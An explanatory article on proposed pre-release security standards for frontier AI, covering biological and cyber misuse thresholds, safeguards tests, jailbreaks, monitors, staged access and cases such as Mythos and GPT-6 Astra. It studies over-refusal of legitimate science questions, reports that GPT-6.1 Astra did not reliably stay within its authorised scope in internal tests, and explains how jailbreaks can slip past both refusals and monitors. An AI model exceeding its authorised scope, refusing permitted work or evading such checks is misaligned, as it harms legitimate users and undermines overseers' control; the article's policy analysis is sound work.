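# International security standards for frontier AI before wide release: biological and cyber misuse

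## What the proposals ask for, and why biology and cyber come first

International security standards for frontier AI are conditions that the most capable general-purpose AI models would have to meet before their developers release them to the public. Governments, AI companies and researchers have proposed versions of the idea since 2023, and most of the proposals focus mainly on two dangers. A capable model might help someone make a biological weapon that they could not have made alone, or break into computer systems faster and more widely than human hackers can. Today there is a patchwork of company policies, voluntary pledges and national or regional laws.

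A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has yet built. Definitions differ in detail. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mainly Chinese writing group with international contributors, uses capability alone, with no fixed threshold for computing power, and counts systems built on a model as well as the model itself. South Korea's AI law considers capability and social impact but also sets a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished. A computing threshold is easier to check than capability, but it is only a proxy, because a developer with a more efficient training method can reach the same capability while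 staying below it.

### Hosted models and published weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*. The developer can keep that file on its own servers and let people send requests to it through a chat application or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests). Or it can publish the file as an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and alter.

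A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, turn customers away or switch the model off. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, after the US Commerce Department barred it from giving any foreign national access to them. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and by that night the company had disabled both models for every customer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic said the order was not justified. Fable 5 was back by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

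A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because copies sit on machines the developer does not control and no one can find and delete them all. Anyone with a copy can usually remove the protections too. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose early versions let users disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. A developer can correct a misjudged hosted release once somebody notices the problem, but an open-weight one lasts for as long as the model is worth running.

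Developers can switch off a hosted model, but that does not take back what users have already learned from it. Also, a thief who copies a hosted model's weights effectively has an open-weight model, which is why most developers' safety policies cover protection against theft as well as conditions for release.

### The condition and its terms

Under nearly all the proposals, if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, its developer does not release it widely until stated protections are in place. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, requires a model that reaches the "High" level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the "Critical" level must have them while it is still in development.

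The passage comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The report compares twelve companies' policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine policies set capability thresholds and nine state when the company would halt a release, but only eight do both, as the full conditional requires. All twelve include provisions for revision, so the condition binds a company only until it changes its policy.

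People can agree to a commitment in this conditional form even if they disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks no model will soon help a terrorist loses nothing by signing, because they expect that the condition will not apply. The disagreement returns when the parties have to settle the specifics, which requires some terminology.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. The term covers a thief who has a model search a bank's software for a way in, but not a model that breaks into the bank while carrying out some other instruction. Anderljung and Hazell also exclude accidents and incompetence, and they concede that what counts as harmful is partly a political question.

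*Uplift* is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already has. If one novice in ten could finish a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and three in ten with a model, the uplift is twenty percentage points. OpenAI's baseline for biological assistance is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Both stay fixed while the public's tools improve, so a model could show large uplift by either measure and still add little to what a rival's product already provides. Anthropic relied on the comparison with rival products in June, when it said that other publicly available models could find the same software flaws that had worried the government.

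A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger protection becomes mandatory. In the Anthropic policy that METR examined, one such level is the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Whoever runs the test has to decide how to measure terms like "significantly".

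A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps people from using a capable model for serious harm. One example is a second program that reads each prompt and blocks requests for help with a dangerous pathogen.

*Staged access* means giving a model to vetted users first, and to everyone else only later or with fewer abilities. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models it switched off in June. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, they are the same underlying model, released to the public with safeguards and to a limited group with some of those safeguards lifted.

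### Why these two dangers

Company policies also single out biological and cyber misuse. According to METR, eleven of the twelve policies list biological weapons or a wider class that includes them, and ten list cyber attacks (eleven, counting Cohere's concern with malware). Only two list persuasion and manipulation.

States have long had the teams of experts needed to build biological weapons and mount serious cyber operations. Biology and cyber come first partly because of the fear that a model could replace such a team. Meta's policy, for instance, describes small cells of low or moderate skill becoming able to carry out complex biological work. Small groups are harder to restrain than large organisations, which have many members who might refuse to take part or reveal the plan, and which an adversary can threaten with retaliation.

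The second reason makes the problem harder because the knowledge that serves an attacker also serves researchers and defenders, so leaving it out of a model would hinder them too. Vaccine development, for example, needs an understanding of how pathogens infect people. The overlap is closer in software, where defenders use the same tools as intruders to look for the same flaws, then repair them. Anderljung and Hazell describe a trade-off between misuse and use, in which a restriction may block more good work than bad. They think restrictions on a model's abilities are warranted when the potential harm is high, other measures fall short, and a targeted way to intervene exists. Severe biological and cyber attacks are strong candidates for meeting the first condition. Much of the dispute over release standards is about whether the other two are met.

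The third reason is that biological and cyber abilities can be tested before release, and a condition that applies before release requires evidence from such tests. An evaluator can compare a model's answers to expert-written biology questions with those of specialists, or measure how much better novices do at a task with the model than without it. METR reports that Anthropic used trials of this sort on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. For cyber ability, the evaluator can build a practice network and see how far a model gets into it. Persuasion is harder to test this way because its effects on a society build up over time and have many causes. Even in biology and cyber, the tests have gaps. Anderljung and Hazell warn that no assessment before deployment will be complete, because the uses of a general-purpose model are difficult to foresee.

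### Where biology and cyber differ

Proposals often name biological and cyber misuse together, but a rule that suits one may not suit the other. The most important difference is how long it takes to put a defence in place. A software company that learns of a flaw can often release a fix within days or weeks. The first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, won authorisation about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating whole populations took longer. Improving ventilation in public buildings or stockpiling masks can take years.

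"Days or weeks" is the favourable case for software, though. A fix protects only those who install it, and many banks, hospitals and utilities run old systems that they cannot easily update. *Bracing for Mythos* (Aryan and Shinde, 2026) reports that flaws in such systems were on the agenda when Indian ministers and bankers met in April 2026 to discuss what new AI models could do.

The attacks also differ in how much physical work they require. A cyber attack can take place entirely on computers, so a sufficiently capable model could carry out every step, whereas a biological attack requires materials, equipment and skilled handwork. Anderljung and Hazell argue that the ability to design a toxin is a problem only if someone can also produce and distribute it. These physical steps create opportunities to intervene outside AI, such as by checking who is buying what. Those opportunities might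 not last. OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology includes a model that can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

These differences affect how much a delay before release helps. If only defenders have a strong cyber model for six weeks, they can use that time to fix vulnerabilities. Six weeks is too short to produce a vaccine, so a biological safeguard has to hold for much longer, or something outside the model has to provide the protection. The World Internet Conference makes a similar general distinction. It prioritizes prompt response where harms are frequent and spread fast. Where harms may be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests of dangerous abilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. Everyday cybercrime fits the first description and an engineered epidemic fits the second, while an attack that disabled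 a country's power grid would fit both.

### From Bletchley to Mythos

In November 2023, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration warns of possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It gives developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety and encourages them to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities, but it sets no threshold or condition for release.

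The condition came six months later, in May 2024, when sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a second summit in Seoul. The AGORA archive reproduces the text in full. Each company promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it had chosen them, and to take input from trusted parties such as its home government. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Four more companies had joined by December 2025.

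In Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They left the numbers and definitions for later.

The subject drew attention beyond specialists in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Τι είναι και τι θέλει το Mythos* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima, the head of the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called in the largest American banks, and officials in Britain and India held their own emergency meetings. The report adds that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, could not say with confidence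 that Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

Heads of government took it up within weeks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese delegations at the Beijing summit in May discussed how to keep the most powerful models from "non-state bad actors". In June, G7 leaders met the heads of the main AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leaders for structured access to frontier models and for cooperation on the gravest risks, including cyber operations and bioterrorism, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*.

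People who agree that something should come before wide release disagree about what it should be. Some would require developers to show, through tests, that a model's safeguards hold against determined misuse. Others would give the model to defenders first, so that they can fix the weaknesses it exposes before attackers have the same tool. A third group expects dangerous abilities to spread whatever developers do, or thinks holding models back would sacrifice too much. They would put the protection outside the model, in more secure software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. People also disagree about whether companies, national governments, coalitions of allies or a world body should set the requirement. This is a separate dispute, since someone can favour strict safeguard tests without trusting any government to run them.

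## The view that a model should pass a safeguards test before wide release

The first view is that a developer must show that a model's safeguards work before releasing it to the public. Legislators have begun to include this idea in proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Commerce Committee, wants an independent audit to confirm a model's safeguards before release, according to *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), a summary of her plan by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps in the country's rules.

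### The case for a release gate

Supporters argue that a mistaken release can be impossible to undo, because a developer cannot recall published weights and nobody can recall a spreading pathogen. If the safeguards get their first real test after release, the public learns of a failure by being harmed. Delay also does some harm, since people go without the model for a while, but that harm is limited and mostly ends when the model comes out.

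Suppose, using invented figures, that a month's delay costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, and that releasing the model untested carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss from release is $10 billion, so a month of testing and repair that halves the chance saves an expected $5 billion, five times the cost of the delay. A serious weakness of this argument is that nobody knows the real probability. The calculation also assumes that testing and repair reduce the overall risk. Holding the model back prevents much less harm if an equally capable one without safeguards is already free to download.

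The second argument is that developers currently judge their own safeguards, even when they have spent heavily on a model and expect a rival to release one soon. Test results are often ambiguous, and a company under pressure has reason to read them favourably even if it is acting in good faith. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute asked the leaders of the US Senate for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. The coalition wrote that voluntary disclosure reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

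Supporters also point out that in other dangerous industries, whoever wants to introduce a hazard already has to produce evidence of safety first. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before a new design carries passengers, a drug company has to run trials before it sells a medicine, and a laboratory needs suitable containment before it starts work on a dangerous pathogen.

The comparison with drug trials is useful for deciding who should carry the burden of proof. It is less useful for judging what a test can prove because, unlike a drug, a safeguard has opponents who will keep looking for ways around it after the test. Burglary ratings for safes are a closer match. Under one common American standard, a safe earns its rating by resisting skilled attackers with specified tools for 15 or 30 minutes of working time. The rating does not cover attackers with better tools or more time.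 A safeguards test would give the same kind of assurance, so a standard would have to state how skilled the testers must be and how long they get.

Supporters differ on what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Cantwell's plan would delay release until an audit confirmed the model's safeguards. The current US review framework is voluntary. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of killing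 or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Under that bill, an inconclusive result would presumably mean release, since the government would have no grounds for a block. All three proposals call for testing before release, but only Cantwell's puts the full burden of proof on the developer.

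### The steps of a safeguards test

A full standard would have six steps, and most of them already appear in some company's policy.

The tester first writes a *threat model*, which describes who might misuse the AI model, what they would try to do, and where the AI model would help them. The small cells described in the Meta policy that METR examined are specific enough to test, whereas "terrorists might use AI" is too vague. Meta has since replaced that policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers loss of control as well as chemical, biological and cyber risks.

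The threat model then guides where to set the capability threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, looks for the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm. According to METR, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for thresholds that are measurable, with at least one above the model's current capabilities. The second requirement ensures that a developer whose model has crossed the earlier thresholds still has another ahead.

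The first evaluation tests the model with its safeguards removed. Developers usually run it on a version they have not trained to refuse, because a refusal to answer a question about pathogens doesn't show whether the model could answer it. The result shows what abilities would be available to anyone who stole the model or got past its safeguards. Testers also have to try hard, with good tools and well-chosen prompts, or they will underestimate the model. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in this way.

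If the model is over the threshold, testers run a second evaluation with the safeguards on. They act as attackers and look for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the safeguards fail. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. A standard has to define what counts as passing. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also signed the September letter, sets a low bar in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which requires reasonable, up-to-date protection against a fixed list of jailbreaks that anyone can easily find. Several frontier models still do not meet this bar.

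Turning such results into an estimate of the remaining risk is harder. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, some developers have begun to write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments like those engineers write for other hazardous systems, and to estimate how well several safeguards work together. These combined estimates can easily be wrong. If a model's refusals and a separate monitor each miss one dangerous request in ten, only one in a hundred will get past both, provided the two fail independently. But a disguise that gets a request past the model's refusals may well get it past the monitor too.

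The fifth step is the release decision. Besides a full release, a developer can release the model with some abilities blocked, release it to fewer people, or hold it until the safeguards improve. Monitoring continues after release because people find new jailbreaks and connect the model to new tools. Gottheimer's bill would also require another review after a substantial modification.

For an open-weight model, the second evaluation and the last step matter little, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. The release decision therefore depends mostly on the first evaluation. If the model without safeguards exceeds the threshold, a strict gate would usually prevent the developer from publishing its weights. The Commons committee treats insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap.

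### Five safeguard practices

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a report by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues published by GovAI and the Safe AI Forum, describes the five practices that developers now rely on. Two change the model, two control its use, and the fifth is the evaluation that informs the release decision. In all twelve policies in METR's comparison, developers promise some protection at deployment, but developers vary widely in how much they disclose about it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The companies named below are therefore examples, and others may use the same methods without saying so.

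In *pre-training data filtering*, the developer uses a program to remove documents that would teach dangerous skills, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, before training the model. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model never acquired. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. In an experiment that Anthropic published the same month, filtering cut a model's score on hazardous questions by about a third, measured relative to chance, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks.

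The main drawback of filtering training data is that it removes knowledge for everyone, including legitimate users. Even a fully licensed vaccine laboratory can't get that knowledge from the model unless the developer trains a second version. Filtering is also less promising against cyber misuse, because a model learns to find software flaws partly by learning to program well. And if a model can search the web, it may find what the filter removed.

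*Post-training* is further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. The developer shows the model examples of dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. Nearly every large developer does this, and it costs little, but the model can end up refusing harmless questions because of their subject, such as a student's question about how bacteria grow. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from refusals towards "safe completions", in which the model answers as fully as it safely can and leaves out hazardous detail. That helps the student, but a specialist may want the omitted detail. Some researchers also try *unlearning*, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

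*Monitoring* adds a second system to check for misuse of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists several kinds of monitor, including content filters, classifiers trained to detect one danger, general language models prompted to look for misuse, and *probes*, which look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. When a monitor detects possible misuse, it can block the answer, or the company can review the account. Anthropic runs classifiers for biological and other weapons on its most capable models. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a two-stage system in which a fast filter picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model checks them for danger.

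Safeguards wrongly block some requests, make service slower or more expensive, and reduce users' privacy somewhat. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from early 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. An average increase in refusals can hide a much larger effect on a few people. If one request in fifty came from a biologist, and all the extra refusals fell on biologists, 19 percent of their requests would be wrongly refused.

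*Access control* means limiting who may use which abilities. A company might check a customer's identity, employer and purpose, then turn off some of the filters for that customer only. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and OpenAI began a trusted-access programme for security work in February 2026. Vetted users get a better model than they would under filtering or refusals. Access control disadvantages people who do legitimate work but cannot easily prove it, such as students, independent security researchers and scientists at institutions unknown to the company. They also have to hand over personal information that other users do not.

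Developers use *pre-deployment evaluation* to learn whether the other four practices are needed and working. The evaluation itself blocks no requests, and its main drawback for users is a later release. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models.

The five practices fail in different ways, which is a reason to use several together. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers, judges that none of the available techniques is wholly reliable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar concession about biology in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), which calls for measures in wider society to complement the technical ones. A test that required perfect safeguards would therefore stop every model above the threshold, so a workable standard has to specify how much failure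 is acceptable.

### Where companies draw the line

There is no common standard yet, so companies set their own thresholds. Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, in place of the CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 levels in its earlier policy. OpenAI's levels are High and Critical.

| Policy | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological (CB-1, CB-2) | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | Significant help for threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, with novel weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 |
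| OpenAI, chemical and biological (High, Critical) | Meaningful help for people with basic technical training to create known threats | Help for an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completion of the whole process without a human |
| OpenAI, cyber (High, Critical) | Automation of attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or of finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
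| Microsoft, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (High, Critical) | Meaningful help for an expert with a new threat, or for a medium-skilled person with a known one | Help for an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all treat a model's help to someone with a basic scientific education as a serious step, but reserve their top level for something worse. Only Microsoft lists low-skilled people separately in its top level. Google DeepMind groups attackers by their resources and considers how much extra harm the model would lead to. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if the companies agree on what it can do.

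Small changes of wording can matter as much. Anthropic's old CBRN-4 level covered a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, for example by speeding up work already under way. CB-2 depends on how much damage the resulting weapon could do. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. On its face, that finding comes closer to meeting the old definition than the new one. Supporters of an outside standard object to Anthropic being free to change the threshold it is measured against, though the new threshold may well be better because it concentrates on the worst outcomes.

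Anthropic has itself proposed a framework for federal legislation that would require developers to test their models for four listed risks, publish a summary of the results, and issue a safety framework and regular risk reports (Anthropic, 2026).

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, went through most of these steps in less than a month. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyber ability. Before it was sure, the company acted as if the model had reached that level and, Reuters reported, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

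On 1 September, in its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model for cyber ability. It began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and promised access to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen that group later.

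The highest danger rating in OpenAI's system changed how the model was released but did not keep it from the public. This is consistent with the framework, which allows the release of a model of any ability if its safeguards are good enough. A supporter of gates can reasonably count this as a success, because people who wanted help with writing or mathematics got the model, and most of them had no use for its ability to attack computer networks. Safety then depends on the model's refusals, though, and how well such safeguards hold against determined users is a separate question.

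The episode is a weaker example of independent control over release, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, made the designation, chose the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient. Outsiders could test and comment, but none could block the release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes the same weakness in Britain, where voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute does not guarantee action when the institute's assessment differs from a company's.

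An outside review might not have taken much longer. If OpenAI had handed Astra to a government reviewer on 7 August, the 30-day review in Gottheimer's bill would have ended on 6 September, three days after the rollout began, or on 6 October with the full extension. This assumes the model was ready for review when OpenAI gave its first warning, which may not be true.

OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public, and it accepts that this slows releases. Reuters reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The case shows that a company will sometimes withhold a model, but it is not evidence about misuse, because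 the reported problem was the model's own conduct.

### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American document from November, proposes replacing the separate company thresholds with a single public scale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

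The proposal is modeled on two classification systems. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three main hazard categories by whether an accident could have consequences beyond the site, across the site, or only in the immediate area. It bases the category largely on how much radioactive material is present, and assumes that the protective systems have failed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, which often have no vaccine or treatment, and requires measures such as full-body suits with their own air supply.

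Both systems rate the hazard separately from the protection, and the release test needs to do the same. Evaluating the model without safeguards would determine its level on the scale, each level would have its own protection requirements, and a second evaluation would check that the model meets them. A developer could no longer argue that a model belongs at a low level because its filters are good. Two companies with equally dangerous models would also face the same requirements, which would remove some of the commercial advantage of being lax.

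The document proposes putting teams of federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check safeguards while a model is still being built. It compares this with the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The document also proposes civil penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work.

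A model's ability is harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium, which an inspector can weigh, and harder to establish than the identity of a stored virus, which a laboratory usually knows. A model's measured ability can rise when someone gives it better tools or asks better questions. Each new model therefore resembles an unidentified sample, which laboratories often handle at a higher level until tests rule out the worst. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August. The proposal also leaves the agencies to decide what each level should contain, which is the hardest question.

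### Arbitrary lines and blocked researchers

Critics object that thresholds are arbitrary. No natural boundary separates "significant" help from help that falls just short of it, and nobody has shown that 50 casualties, the figure in Anthropic's bill, is a better trigger than 20 or 200. Two almost identical models could fall on opposite sides of a threshold and face very different rules.

Supporters can accept these objections and still want a fixed threshold. A speed limit of 70 is no more natural than one of 68, but drivers know in advance what it requires and a court can tell whether someone broke it. Without a fixed threshold, people would make the decision later, when they already know which answer would be convenient. This argument justifies choosing a somewhat arbitrary threshold, but it is less convincing as an answer to errors in measuring the model. Treating a close result as crossing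 the threshold is a sensible precaution. But if the tests become too easy for every new model, developers will never be able to rule out dangerous capabilities, and they can no longer use the threshold to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. A standard would need harder tests as models improve.

The other objection is that most of the questions blocked by even an accurate filter will be legitimate, because nearly everyone who asks a model about bacteria or software flaws has a good reason. If a million biology questions included ten from people with bad intentions, a filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate question in a thousand would stop about a thousand legitimate questions and at most ten dangerous ones.

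There is limited evidence that safeguards block harmless scientific questions. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) put 73 harmless science questions to consumer chatbots. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked three of them, about 4 percent, on subjects such as storing protein samples and growing bacteria. Richter also counts answers without numbers as excessively cautious, and by that measure ChatGPT failed on more than half of the questions. But the questions did not ask for numbers, and a chatbot may omit them to keep an answer short. The three blocked questions are stronger evidence, though they come from one researcher and a small sample.

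Supporters acknowledge that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work, but reply that better design can reduce the problem. A filter can target the few steps that matter most for a weapon and leave general microbiology alone, and developers can give vetted researchers a less restricted version. This reply is fairly strong for a university virologist, whose employer can vouch for her, but weaker for security workers. Many of those who protect hospitals, small firms and free software have no large institution to vouch for them, and they often need the same abilities as an attacker. If the public version refuses their requests while criminals find a way around the refusals, the safeguard gives attackers an advantage over defenders.

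## The view that defenders should get the model first

Supporters of the second view expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever any one developer does. If they are right, holding a model back only delays that spread, and the benefit depends on how people use the delay. They want defenders to have the model during that time, to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

### The adaptation buffer

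In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner starts from the observation that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper because chips and training methods improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Training it in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

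For misuse, the falling cost matters more. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid remains just as dangerous once better models exist. To keep that ability out of reach permanently, a government would have to monitor more and more developers with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough and every landowner came under scrutiny. She thinks such a regime would fail and would seriously damage freedom.

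Toner still sees a use for restrictions. She calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability the *adaptation buffer*, and she favours modest delays that lengthen it, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. Better forecasts also help, because people can start preparing sooner. The length of the buffer has to be measured, and Toner warns that it could be too short if AI advances very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking.

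Giving defenders the best models is only part of what she would do with the time. For cybersecurity, she also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a major attack. Most of her biological measures, such as stockpiling protective equipment and tracking disease, need little or no AI. She calls both lists sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

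### Four places to intervene

Bernardi and colleagues sort these measures by where they act on a five-step path to harm: someone develops a capability, other people get access to it, someone uses it harmfully, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Measures at the first two steps limit the capability. Measures at the other three, which they call *adaptation*, aim to avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

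| Type of measure | Cyber attack on a power grid | Engineered outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the capability | Keep a model's hacking abilities from the public | Filter dangerous biology out of the training data |
| Avoid the harmful use | Detect and prosecute attackers across borders | Check who is ordering synthetic DNA, and what it encodes |
| Defend against it | Find and fix flaws in the grid's software | Clean indoor air, masks, vaccines given in advance |
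| Remedy the damage | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Early detection, treatment, rapid vaccine production |

The cyber column largely follows an example from Bernardi and colleagues. The biological column extends their categories, mostly to measures on Toner's list, with the first infections treated as the initial harm.

Staged access belongs in the first row because it controls who has the model. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because the delay gives society time to work on the other three. It suits software better than biology because a strong cyber model can do much of the work in the third row itself, by finding flaws and drafting repairs, while people still have to install biological defenses such as air filters in schools.

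### Who gets in, and what they can do

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software so that they could search their own code for flaws. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, all of which had to meet the company's requirements. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the new members came from more than 15 countries.

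In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme, which had given security teams versions of its public models with fewer safeguards. The combined Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. All three include the same models, among them Mythos 5.1, and the higher tiers have fewer restrictions:

- The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers can apply, and so can researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
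- The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Only organisations can apply.
- The Specialized tier is for a small group with permission to test safety-critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

OpenAI offered broader access from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February, uses automated identity checks to let security workers past some of the safeguards. In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer limits on security work (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). OpenAI reserves some tiers for users willing to prove that they are defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government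 Agencies*.

OpenAI now also supplies its cyber models through a programme called Daybreak. Users include a NATO agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

An identity check can't establish what a customer will do with the model, but logging can help detect misuse. The model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can record each request and compare it with the work the customer described. If it finds misuse, it can tighten the restrictions or close the account. OpenAI wants to keep that power after deployment, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

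### What the head start has produced

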